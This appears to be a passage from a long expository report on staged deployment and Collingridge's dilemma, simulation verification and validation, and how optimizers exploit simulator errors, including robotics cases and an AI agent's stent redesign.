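- **Harm done by the pilot.** A pilot that reaches 2% of users and does 2% of the damage costs another 2 on average. But if the harm can spread beyond the pilot group, as with a gene drive (a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population), the pilot could cause the entire loss of 500. It is then worth −25 however well it detects harm.

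### The cost of leaving things as they are

The example gives not deploying a value of zero, which is wrong for a vaccine during an epidemic or anything else that would relieve an existing harm. If not deploying is instead valued at −30, immediate deployment, at −20, becomes the better of the two all-or-nothing choices. A pilot then has to do better than −20 after counting any harm that continues while it runs. Croy similarly argues that a less flexible but faster approach can be reasonable for urgent problems such as the search for a cure for AIDS.

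Sometimes acting and waiting both have irreversible effects. People have argued for postponing controls on greenhouse gases because climate science is improving and money spent on controls can't be recovered. According to the OECD chapter, warming continues during the delay, and some of its damage may be permanent too. Genus and Stirling see climate change as a serious difficulty for Collingridge because it seems to require rapid, large-scale change, while he recommended small steps. They suggest that many small steps can add up to a large change, but do not think this removes the tension.

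Waiting and running a pilot also teach different things. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that is deciding when to adopt AI. By waiting, the firm finds out how good AI becomes, but it doesn't learn how to use AI in its own work. A pilot is better than waiting only if this practical knowledge is worth more than the pilot costs. (Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and the result comes from a model, not from data on companies.)

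### Knowledge that comes only from wide use

The economists who have modelled AI regulation disagree about whether to slow adoption, largely because they make different assumptions about where knowledge comes from.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a technology's risks over time. The best policy in the model is therefore gradual adoption, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth can even justify slower adoption.

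Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and also considers the opposite case, in which harms appear only in real use. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible adoption that has taken place, so a pilot on 5% of users has a 5% chance of revealing it, and full adoption is certain to reveal it.

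The pilot example shows how much this matters. Suppose its numbers apply to one year of use, a second year would be the same, and the organisation can withdraw the product in between. Deploying it to everyone loses 20 on average in the first year. The organisation then knows whether the product is harmful and continues only if it isn't, so it gains 80 on average in the second year. The total is 60, so it should deploy to everyone immediately. If it can't withdraw what it has released, full deployment loses 40 on average over the two years, and no smaller first release breaks even.

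Gans's argument therefore depends on a strong form of reversibility, in which withdrawing the product also ends the harm. In the example, the first year still carries a one-in-five chance of losing 500. A company might accept that risk for a harm such as bad advice from a chatbot, but not for one that could destroy the company or kill people.

The argument also assumes that small trials reveal little. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) uses a formula in which the first users can reveal more than later ones. If the chance of learning rises with the square root of the pilot's size, a pilot on about 6% of users has a 25% chance of producing information. In Gans's model, the pilot would need 25% of users to have the same chance. Which assumption is more realistic depends on the harm. A pilot with a few thousand users may be enough to reveal that a chatbot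 gives dangerous medical advice, but not what happens to a school system when every pupil has one.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend that a regulator either permit release or require a limited test, then use the test results to decide between wider release and withdrawal. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a company running such a test voluntarily. In their model, even a successful test leaves some uncertainty, because short-run effects can differ from long-run effects.

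In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both use and the passage of time, because some side effects become visible only after enough of both. They assume that scaling up is irreversible and that the company may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The company can go more slowly if it has private reasons for caution, and on their assumptions this never leaves society worse off. The cap works only if the regulator keeps getting new evidence and can enforce the limit.

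### Stopping once people have a stake

All these calculations assume that the organisation stops if it sees evidence of harm. If it would stop only with probability *s* in the pilot example, the value of the pilot becomes −25 + 100*ds*. When *s* is 0.5, the pilot has to detect harm more than half the time to be worth running. When *s* is below 0.25, even a pilot that always detects harm isn't worth running.

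Each stage can make *s* smaller, because it adds staff, suppliers, customers and investors who would lose if the project stopped. Collingridge described several such pressures, which Genus and Stirling think his later readers have neglected. Competing firms or countries may race to improve one technology instead of exploring alternatives. Experts whose work depends on the technology may be too optimistic about it and shield it from criticism.

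The effects of a mistake can also hide it. Collingridge described this pattern in energy planning and called it the hedging circle. Planners who fear shortages build enough power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand. Consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful, so the forecast seems to have been right. Adding power stations one at a time would not expose this error, because each new one appears to confirm the plan.

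Letting someone with less at stake decide whether to stop, such as the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal, may help. Collingridge wanted rival interests to share power, each with a veto. But Genus and Stirling criticize him for not explaining how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them real influence over more powerful groups. They think later work on responsible innovation still struggles with both questions. Giving every group a veto can also block a useful technology as easily as a harmful one, and Collingridge's scheme doesn't prevent this.

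### The dilemma in AI policy

Recent writers on AI policy often use the dilemma as a reason to act early. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which rates how prepared countries are for the possibility of conscious AI, uses it to argue for building the necessary institutions now instead of waiting for proof. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs it with the "pacing problem", which is that legal institutions can't keep up with technological change. Most experts surveyed for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade. One objected, calling the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

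The dilemma alone does not justify early action, because early regulators will know little, their rules are likely to contain mistakes, and rules can become entrenched too. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep regulation flexible enough to follow the evidence, or study early on the futures a technology might bring. Collingridge would have distrusted the second. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) is closer to his view and stresses that he did not consider the dilemma insurmountable and wanted governance that adapts to new evidence.

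*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends a similar approach to the rules themselves, treating AI policies as provisional and planning from the start how to revise or withdraw them. Regulators would then need to decide in advance what to measure, since they may learn little from a rule or a pilot that nobody monitors.

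## How simulation models are checked against reality

A simulation can reveal only the problems that follow from its own equations and inputs, so engineers check it in three ways before they rely on it. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation tests how well those equations describe the real system for a stated use. *Verification of Codes and Calculations* (Roache, 1998) sums up verification as "solving the equations right" and validation as "solving the right equations". Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be, and why.

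An example with invented numbers shows how the checks work together. Engineers want to know how much heat a finned metal tube, like those in a car radiator, gives off to the air.

### Verification

The equations for moving air rarely have exact solutions, so the computer divides the tube and the air into a grid of small cells and calculates an approximate answer. That answer can be wrong because the program contains a mistake or because the cells are too large, and engineers check for each separately.

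To find programming mistakes, engineers need a problem with a known answer. *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology* (Freitas, 2010) describes a way to make one, called the method of manufactured solutions. An engineer picks a formula for the temperature at every point and substitutes it into the equations. The formula doesn't solve them, so there is a remainder. Adding this remainder to the equations as an artificial heat source makes the formula an exact solution. The engineer then runs the program on the altered problem and checks that its answers approach the formula at the expected rate as the cells shrink. Unrealistic formulas often work better than realistic ones, because in realistic flows some terms of the equations are close to zero, and a mistake in those terms could go unnoticed.

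Running the program is clearly better than reading it for this purpose. Roache doesn't count reading source code as verification, and thinks that only very strange code could pass a thorough test of this kind and still be wrong. Basili and Selby's testers did much worse, but they had to recognize failures for themselves, whereas in this kind of test the engineer knows the right answer at every point.

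Suppose the program passes. The engineers now simulate the real tube on three grids, each twice as fine as the last, and get 0.84, 0.96 and 0.99 kilowatts. The first refinement changed the answer by 0.12 and the second by 0.03. If the error is proportional to the cell width raised to some power *p*, each halving of the width divides the change by 2ᵖ, so

2ᵖ = 0.12 / 0.03 = 4, which gives p = 2.

This is called second-order convergence. Programmers who used a second-order method should see it, and a very different rate would suggest a mistake or grids that are still too coarse. Further refinements would add a quarter of 0.03, then a quarter of that, and so on, for a total of 0.01, so the answers are heading towards 1.00. Lewis Fry Richardson published this kind of extrapolation in 1910, in a paper on the stresses in a masonry dam.

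The result from the finest grid is therefore off by about 0.01. Because this is only an estimate, Freitas recommends multiplying it by 1.25, a safety factor that comes from several hundred case studies and is meant to cover the true error 95% of the time. The product, 0.0125, is about two standard uncertainties, so one standard uncertainty (roughly the typical size of an error) is about 0.006, which the example rounds up to 0.01.

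Freitas also tried the method on a simulated explosion in a box of fluid. Four fairly coarse grids gave a predicted range for the pressure at each of three places. A finer grid then gave pressures inside all three ranges. In a corner, for example, the pressure was 15.47 megapascals, and the predicted range was 15.18 to 15.50.

Roache (2006), in *Recent Developments in Verification and Validation*, criticizes a proposal to average the answers of several programs and use this "consensus mean" in place of experiments. For the tube, the average of the three grids' answers is 0.93, which is worse than the finest grid's answer alone, and the correct solution of the equations lies above all three. As with the panels of AI judges, agreement is weak evidence when the errors are all in the same direction.

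### Validation

Verification can't show whether the equations are the right ones. A program can converge on an answer far from the real tube's behavior, so the engineers build the tube and measure its output, which is 1.08 kilowatts.

ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20, sets out how to interpret the difference. (ASME is the American Society of Mechanical Engineers.) The comparison error *E* is the simulated value *S* minus the experimental value *D*:

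E = S − D = 0.99 − 1.08 = −0.09.

The model's equations may be at fault, but so may the grid, the inputs or the measurement. Suppose the standard uncertainties are 0.01 for the numerical solution, 0.02 for the inputs and 0.03 for the measurement. If these errors are independent, they will partly cancel, so the engineers add their squares:

u_val = √(0.01² + 0.02² + 0.03²) ≈ 0.037.

The error of the model itself should lie within E ± 2u_val, here −0.165 to −0.015, with 95% probability if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. Zero is outside this range, so the gap points to a fault in the model, although the code is sound. The equations may leave out something that carries heat away, such as radiation. A finer grid wouldn't fix this, because the answers are converging on 1.00, which is still 0.08 too low. The evidence is fairly strong, but 0.08 is only just more than twice the combined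 uncertainty.

The engineers would then revise the model and repeat the comparison. ASME does this in its worked example, also about a finned tube, by adding to the model how easily heat crosses the joint between fin and tube.

Uncertainty quantification supplies the figures that go into u_val. For example, if the engineers know the airspeed to within 4%, and each 1% changes the heat by 0.005 kilowatts, the airspeed contributes 0.02 kilowatts. When many inputs are uncertain, they can run the simulation repeatedly with randomly drawn values and see how much the results vary. Both methods cover only the uncertainties the engineers have thought of. If they don't know that a thermometer reads low, they will attribute its error to the model.

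A poor experiment can also hide a model's faults. If the measurement uncertainty were 0.10 instead of 0.03, the range for the model's error would run from about −0.30 to +0.12. The same gap of 0.09 would then be no evidence of a fault, even though the model was no better. This is partly why it matters that V&V 20 estimates the model's error. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020) stress in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard* that the procedure is not a pass/fail exercise.

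Someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. Roache (2008), in *Validation*, leaves this decision to a later step, because 5% agreement may be enough for one project and not for another. Several projects can then use the same comparison. The ecologist Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, makes the decision part of validation, which for him means showing that a model meets performance requirements stated in advance. This makes it harder for a team to choose its tolerance after seeing the result.

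### Blind predictions

The engineers could also close the gap by adjusting a coefficient until the simulation gives 1.08. Roache calls this calibration and accepts that models often need it, but a match obtained this way is not evidence that the model is right. Evidence has to come from data the modellers did not use for tuning. A blind prediction challenge guarantees this by making modellers submit their answers before they see the measurements.

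In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested a wind turbine with a 10-metre rotor in a large NASA wind tunnel and asked modellers to predict its performance. Simms, Schreck and colleagues published the comparison in 2001 as *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel*. In the easiest conditions, with a steady wind straight at the turbine and no stall (the loss of lift when air separates from the blades), the predictions of power ranged from 25% to 175% of the measured value. At higher wind speeds, when the blades stalled, they ranged from 30% to 275%.

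The wind tunnel had removed the gusts that make outdoor tests hard to interpret, so most of this spread must have come from the models and the people using them. Some predictions were close, but a designer with only one of them could not have known whether it was accurate. The figures describe the models of 2000, not current ones. They also show how large the errors can be when modellers cannot adjust their answers.

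### NASA's credibility levels

People who make decisions from a simulation usually can't repeat all these checks, so they need a summary of the evidence. NASA developed one after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. The current version, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), rates a simulation from 0 to 4 on eleven factors. Five concern how the team developed the model, including verification, validation and the quality of the data. The other six concern a particular use of it, including the inputs, the uncertainty of the results and how sensitive they are to changes in the inputs. The ratings for validation and for suitability to the proposed use work roughly as follows:

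| Level | Validation | Suitability for the proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Results match measurements of the real system, in its operating environment and over its full range | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Important results match measurements of the real system in a representative environment | Within the range where the team verified the model, with minor differences from earlier uses |
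| 2 | Some important results match measurements of a similar system | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences from earlier uses |
| 1 | The model's concept and specifications suit the problem | Right type and purpose, but a first use or very different from earlier ones |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

At levels 2 to 4, a team can compare its model with a more detailed simulation instead of with measurements, but only if that simulation has reached the same level.

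The levels rate the evidence for a model. NASA acknowledges that nobody can assess credibility directly. A level 3 doesn't correspond to a particular size of error or a probability that the answer is right. NASA also advises against combining the ratings, since good management of the software can't make up for missing measurements, so the decision-maker gets eleven ratings and has to judge what they mean together.

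Each project also has to set its own criteria for a "match". NASA's minimum is some overlap between the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the data. The finned-tube simulation meets this minimum. Allowing two standard uncertainties each way, its range is about 0.945 to 1.035 and the experiment's is 1.02 to 1.14. A project that required only this overlap would accept a model that is probably faulty according to the V&V 20 calculation.

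Engineers most need a simulation of a new design before it is built, when they have no measurements of the real system to check the simulation against. The top ratings are easiest to get for a familiar system in familiar use, where a simulation adds the least.

### Why validation does not carry over to new conditions

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module, distinguishes the conditions under which engineers have tested a model from those under which they intend to use it. A prediction between tested conditions is an interpolation, and one beyond them is an extrapolation. Engineers who want a traffic model for rush hour, for example, should test it on rush-hour data rather than data from a quiet Sunday morning.

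In the finned tube example, suppose the missing heat is radiation and the engineers compensate by raising another coefficient by about 9%. The simulation now matches the experiment at the tested temperature, but this match doesn't show whether the model will work at higher temperatures. Radiation increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, much faster than the heat carried off by moving air, so the tuned model will greatly underestimate the heat lost by a very hot tube.

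Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories separate the uncertainties that "travel" with a model to new uses from those that belong only to the validation test. For example, an error in the test's thermometer affects only the test results, while a model that leaves out radiation will have that flaw in every use. Engineers can measure a model's error at several tested conditions and extend the trend to an untested one, but this assumes the trend continues, as it does with reliability growth models.

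A well-known paper goes further. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They use "verify" in its everyday sense of establishing truth, and accept that a program's mathematics can be checked. Their objections concern the step from the mathematics to the world:

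- Natural systems are open. A model of groundwater needs the properties of rock that nobody has measured everywhere, and it averages over details smaller than its cells.
- Different models can give the same output, and two errors can cancel, so a faulty model may fit the data.
- Inferring that a model is true because its prediction came true is a logical fallacy. If someone plans to stay at home when it rains, finding them at home doesn't show that it is raining.
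- A model that fits the past may not fit the future. Small errors can grow over time, and the system itself can change.

Oreskes and colleagues were concerned about uses such as the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the growth of small errors matters a great deal. If one model of a leak assumes a constant rate and another assumes the rate grows by 0.1% a year, the predicted rates differ by 1% after ten years, which is probably too little to measure. After 10,000 years they differ by a factor of about 22,000.

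Some critics object to words like "validated" because they suggest that the question of whether a model is sound is closed. They would prefer people to describe a model's fit as good, fair or poor. They do not reject models themselves, and they accept that more matching observations, and more varied ones, make it more probable that a model is sound, but they hold that this confirmation is always a matter of degree.

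Roache replied that they "clearly have no intuitive concept of error tolerance, or of range of applicability". An engineer who needs to know the heat from a tube to within 10% needs only a model that is accurate enough across the tube's operating conditions, not a true one. Rykiel likewise thinks that a test against data can show a model to be acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated context, though he agrees that it can't prove the model's scientific content. If the context changes, the modellers have to validate the model again.

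The two sides disagree less than Roache's tone suggests. He too thinks that people can validate only particular calculations, not a program in general, and he leaves decisions about extrapolation to experts' judgement. Error tolerance is a good answer to Oreskes and colleagues when engineers can run an experiment across the whole range of use, as they often can with a tube in a laboratory, but it doesn't help much with a repository, because nobody can measure the error 10,000 years from now. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, think that engineers can do verification with high confidence and that validation is the main bottleneck.

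A model can also mislead when its equations are correct, if its users choose conditions that are too easy. The engineers David Alderson and John Doyle pointed out in 2010, in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications for Network-Centric Infrastructures*, that simulation and rapid prototyping had become powerful enough to demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently idealized conditions. The real system has to be robust enough to cope with everything the demonstration left out. The safety researcher David Woods later named this problem "Doyle's catch". A successful demonstration is therefore better evidence if somebody other than the designers chose the conditions and tried to make them difficult. (An optimizer that searches for the plan with the best simulated result can find the flattering conditions without anyone intending it.)

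### Digital twins

One way to keep a model within the conditions it fits is to keep updating it. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) describes a digital twin as a virtual representation of a particular natural, engineered or social system. Data from the real system continually update the twin, and its predictions inform decisions about the system. A model of an aircraft engine could be a digital twin if it takes in data from one particular engine after each flight and helps decide when mechanics should service that engine. An ordinary engine simulation does not qualify because it lacks this two-way flow of information.

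A digital twin might have helped with the Aloha aircraft, whose years in salty air made it so different from Boeing's test section. The US Air Force has a programme to build twins of individual airframes so that it can plan maintenance around each one's condition. The National Academies found that significant gaps must be closed before the Department of Defense can adopt digital twins, including how to connect simulations of very small structures with those of very large ones.

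Updating a model makes it harder to validate in some ways. The real system ages, engineers replace sensors, and the model itself keeps changing, so a check made last year may no longer apply. The system may also reach a state far from any the engineers considered when they first verified the program. The National Academies therefore call for continual verification and validation. They say research is needed on how to do this and on how to predict beyond the available data.

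Updating a digital twin with new data also calibrates it. If the twin's equations leave something out, each update can compensate by moving other parameters away from their true values, and the twin will keep matching the system until conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues describe models that need such repeated adjustment as having "forced empirical adequacy". Recording each prediction before the data arrive is fairer, and makes ordinary operation a series of small blind tests. This works well for common events such as gradual wear, but it provides little evidence about rare failures because a well-maintained fleet has few of them.

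Some participants across the National Academies' information-gathering sessions said that the publicity around digital twins currently outweighs the evidence of their success. Many of the best examples are expensive and custom-built by experts for one application, so success with one system is limited evidence that a twin of another system will work.

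## How optimizers exploit errors in a simulator

Engineers often use a simulator to compare thousands of designs and pick the best one. A simulator that did well in validation may still be badly wrong about a few unusual designs. An engineer who simulates one ordinary design will probably never run into those errors. An optimizer, a program that searches for the design with the highest score, tends to find them because a design that the simulator overrates is more likely to rank first. Researchers call this model exploitation.

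### The optimizer's curse

Purely random errors cause a mild version of the problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is usually too high.

Suppose that all the designs are equally good, and that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all *n* errors are below x is

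Φ(x)ⁿ.

Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest error. For 100 designs, Φ(x) must be 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.993, so x is about 2.46. The mean is slightly higher, so the simulator overrates the best-looking of 100 designs by about 2.5 on average. This average is 1.5 for 10 designs and 3.2 for 1,000. It is also proportional to the size of the errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives it as the spread of the errors times a factor that grows with the number of options.

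Auctions show the same effect, known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* cites a review of the evidence that found groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned part of the predicted profit. When Alaska auctioned leases on its North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million.

If designs differ in true quality, searching still helps, but part of the winner's apparent lead over the average design comes from simulator error. The last two columns below assume that true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, in which case half of the lead is real.

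| Designs compared | Overrating if all are equally good | Winner's real lead if quality varies | Overrating if quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The overrating is smaller when quality varies. Consistent with this, Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction to their paper that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart.

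Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian analysis, which pulls each estimate towards what people would have expected beforehand, and pulls less reliable estimates further. Suppose a familiar design scores 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and an exotic one scores 3 with a standard error of 2. If designs of this kind average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted scores are 1.6 and 0.6, so the familiar design ranks higher. To make this adjustment, engineers need to know how unreliable the simulator is for each design, but they have usually tested it least on exotic ones.

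The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent, but a simulator that leaves out some physics will overrate every design that benefits from the omission. An optimizer that improves a design step by step can keep moving in the direction where this error grows, until the simulator overrates the design by far more than three standard deviations.

### Searches that found the flaws

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve designs in software by copying and varying the ones that score best. Several of these searches found simulator flaws that the simulator's developers did not know about.

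- Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures that could swim. His program calculated motion in small time steps, using a simple method that worked well for typical movements but built up errors in fast ones. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which gave them free energy and impossible speeds.
- In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost immediately he got nearly perfect solutions. They braked so violently that the force was too large a number for the program to store, so it rolled over to zero and the simulator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.
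- William Punch worked with physicists to find arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model, the search then broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Better verification could have caught the errors in the swimming and braking programs. Problems with the carbon model were harder to spot in advance. The physicists had vetted it well, but apparently only for arrangements that a physicist would consider. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly for being surprising, so the collection doesn't show how often optimizers exploit such errors. They also point out that these searches are a good way to find bugs.

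Most examples now come from robotics. Engineers commonly train a robot's policy (the rule that chooses its action in each situation) in a simulator, by rewarding it for good results over many attempts. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a review, warns that a policy can perform very well in simulation just by exploiting the simulator's inaccuracies. *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper on a walking research robot, reports that this happened in the project's early experiments.

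*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured how misleading a simulated score can be. The simulator was a neural network that predicts the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Singh trained one policy in the published version of the simulator and three more in versions rebuilt from recordings its developers had released. The policies from the rebuilt versions earned simulated rewards of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while the one from the published version earned 2.07. Singh then ran all four in a separate physics model, where the policy with the lowest simulated reward fell in 10% of its runs and the other three fell every time.

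The recordings contained no falls, so the rebuilt simulators almost never predicted one, and the policies were not penalized for movements that would have toppled the robot. The policies ended up in states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the states the developers' own policy reached.

Making the predictions more accurate did not solve the problem. Singh trained 18 copies of the published simulator further on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. Testing each simulator by running a known walking policy in it was a much better way than measuring its accuracy to predict whether it would produce walking policies. That result comes from a secondary analysis of one robot and one gait, and Singh used no real hardware.

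Simulated and real performance can differ even when the optimizer hasn't exploited errors in the simulator. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) checked 2,880 simulated attempts at seven tasks by eight robot models, looking for successes that depended on physically false contacts between objects. These successes were rare and did not explain why simulated and real results differed, and removing them did not change the ranking of the models. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes the gap as many smaller gaps, each caused by a different real-world mechanism that the simulator fails to reproduce.

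### Why some exploitation is almost unavoidable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let J(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect in the real world, with later rewards counting for less, and let J′(π) be its expected reward in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π₁ and π₂, for which

J(π₁) > J(π₂) and J′(π₂) > J′(π₁).

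A simulator is exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real world. A simulator can therefore get every score wrong and still be safe to optimize, as long as it ranks the policies correctly. Even a very accurate simulator can be exploitable if its small errors reverse the order of two policies.

For large sets of policies, the paper proves that every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real world does, or either the simulator or the real world gives every policy the same score. The idea behind the proof is to treat policies as points on a map, where a small change to a policy is a small step. At each point, real performance improves fastest in one direction and simulated performance improves fastest in another, possibly the same one. If the real direction is north and the simulated one is north-east,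 a small step east-south-east makes the policy slightly worse in reality but slightly better in the simulator, so the simulator ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Such a step exists wherever the two directions differ. A simulator avoids this only if the directions agree everywhere, in which case it ranks every pair of policies correctly.

The proof requires a set that contains at least one policy and all small variations of it. Restricting the search to nearly optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem, because that set also contains a policy and all its small variations. A short list of fixed policies may avoid it, but the paper identifies no general conditions that guarantee this.

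The theorem counts even a tiny reversal as exploitation, and an engineer may not care about one. The paper therefore also asks when a simulator can be sure to avoid reversals larger than some tolerance ε, meaning that each side prefers its favourite by more than ε. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Let δ be the simulator's largest error about what happens next, in any state and after any action, measured as a difference in probability. No reversal can exceed ε as long as the planning horizon (roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still matter) is at most

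H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ].

If the tolerance is 1, which is the most a policy can earn in one step, and the error is 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps, so planning about ten times as far ahead takes a simulator a hundred times as accurate. If engineers plan 100 steps ahead with a 1% error, the formula allows reversals of up to about 50, which is half the maximum total reward.

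This guarantee is for the worst case, and most reversals will be smaller. It is also hard to use, because it covers only systems with a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the largest error anywhere, not the average. A simulator that is excellent on level ground but never predicts a fall has a δ close to 1, so its safe horizon is barely longer than 1 + ε steps. Few engineers could measure δ for a complicated system, because they would have to test it in every state.

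### Making a simulator harder to exploit

Much of the evidence on defences comes from experiments that use a second simulator in place of the real world. These experiments can show that a defence reduces exploitation of one simulator's errors, but not how well it will work on a physical machine.

A common defence is to vary the simulator's parameters from run to run, such as the friction, the robot's mass and the strength of its motors, so that a gait that works only at one value of friction gets a poor average score. This protects against wrong values but not against missing physics, because every run leaves out the same effects. Varying the density of the water would probably not have stopped Sims's creatures from twitching. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tries to cover some of the missing effects by disturbing the forces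 at the robot's joints in ways that depend on the robot's state. The resulting policies controlled a real humanoid robot, TOCABI, without further training.

Such defences can make training worse. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a position paper, argues that efforts to match the real world can constrain a policy so tightly that it explores too little, and can tie a project to one simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) instead adjusts the robot's motor controllers until the real joints respond like the simulated ones.

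Engineers can also train several models on the same data as an ensemble. The models tend to disagree where the data are thin, so subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the reward discourages the policy from going there. In Singh's study, disagreement identified the worst predictions well but estimated the size of their errors poorly. The true outcome fell within one standard deviation of the prediction only 4.6% of the time, when it should have done so about 68% of the time.

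The size of the penalty is therefore hard to choose. When Singh trained an ensemble on the recordings without falls, one policy stood still and another fell every time. In a simulator trained on far more data, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each simulated run after a single step. Models trained on the same data can also make the same error, as can a panel of similar AI judges, and the penalty is then small because their predictions agree.

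Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train the simulator against an adversary. Ordinary training minimizes the average error of the predictions. They instead look for the simulator that minimizes

max over π of | V(π) − V′(π) |,

where V(π) is the real value of a policy and V′(π) its simulated value. In practice, they reward a separate policy for reaching states where the simulator predicts badly, collect real data there, retrain the simulator and repeat.

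On five control tasks, adversarial training of the simulator reduced error in the most sensitive regions, such as contacts and joint limits, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 compared with ordinary training. For a simulated pendulum, average error, the usual measure of accuracy, rose by 38%, while error in the sensitive regions fell by more than half. In a separate experiment on four tasks, policies trained only in the adversarial simulators came close to the best possible performance, while those trained in ordinary simulators failed on three.

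The "real" environment in these tests was itself a physics simulator, where a crash does no damage. On a physical machine, the method would, by design, steer toward the situations that engineers understand least. Training entirely on hardware avoids the simulator's errors but can wear out the robot. The robot in *The Open Ant* gradually wore holes in its feet.

*Simulation Distillation* (2026) gets some of the same benefit more safely. It adds bad actions to the simulated training data so the model learns about mistakes and recoveries, then uses a small amount of real data to correct the model's predictions of motion. On a real four-legged robot crossing a slippery slope, the correction reduced the average prediction error from 0.076 to 0.019. The uncorrected model had predicted that the feet would grip, but after the correction the planner chose movements that allowed for slipping.

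Engineers can also limit what the optimizer may choose. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish with a crude simulator that takes little compute to run. When a policy had direct control of the simulated motor, it commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor can't reproduce. So the researchers let the policy set only a handful of swimming parameters. The simulator then had to be accurate only for the motions those parameters could produce. The researchers never ran the unrestricted policy on the fish, so they can't say how much the restriction helped. Such a restriction also rules out any better way of swimming that the parameters can't produce.

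### Rechecking the winner in a second model

A more detailed simulation is often too slow for a search but fast enough to check the winning design. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check on a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. Doctors crimp a stent onto a balloon and inflate the balloon inside the vessel, which strains the metal most at the bends in the struts.

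An AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model and run up to 15 simulations, each taking about two hours. To make this possible, the researchers used a simplified model that included the expansion but left out the crimping and the damage to the metal. The agent reduced the strain in the most strained bends by 32%, for $19 in AI model fees. Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, reduced it by 10% from the same starting design with the same number of simulations.

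The optimizer's curse explains very little of the 32%. Rebuilding the same design with a new mesh changed its score by at most 0.003. Even if the standard deviation of this noise were 0.003, picking the best of 14 designs would overrate the winner by only about 0.005, and the agent improved the score by 0.052. A systematic error in the simplified model was the greater risk.

A colleague therefore ran one of the agent's earlier designs through a detailed model of crimping and expansion, which took 39 hours. The design had scored 25% better than the original in the simplified model. In the detailed model it was 14% better, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage. The detailed model also showed side effects that the simplified one could not have shown. The new stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, neighbouring bends touched when it was fully crimped, and damage passed a critical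 level in 8.6% of the metal, up from 7.0%.

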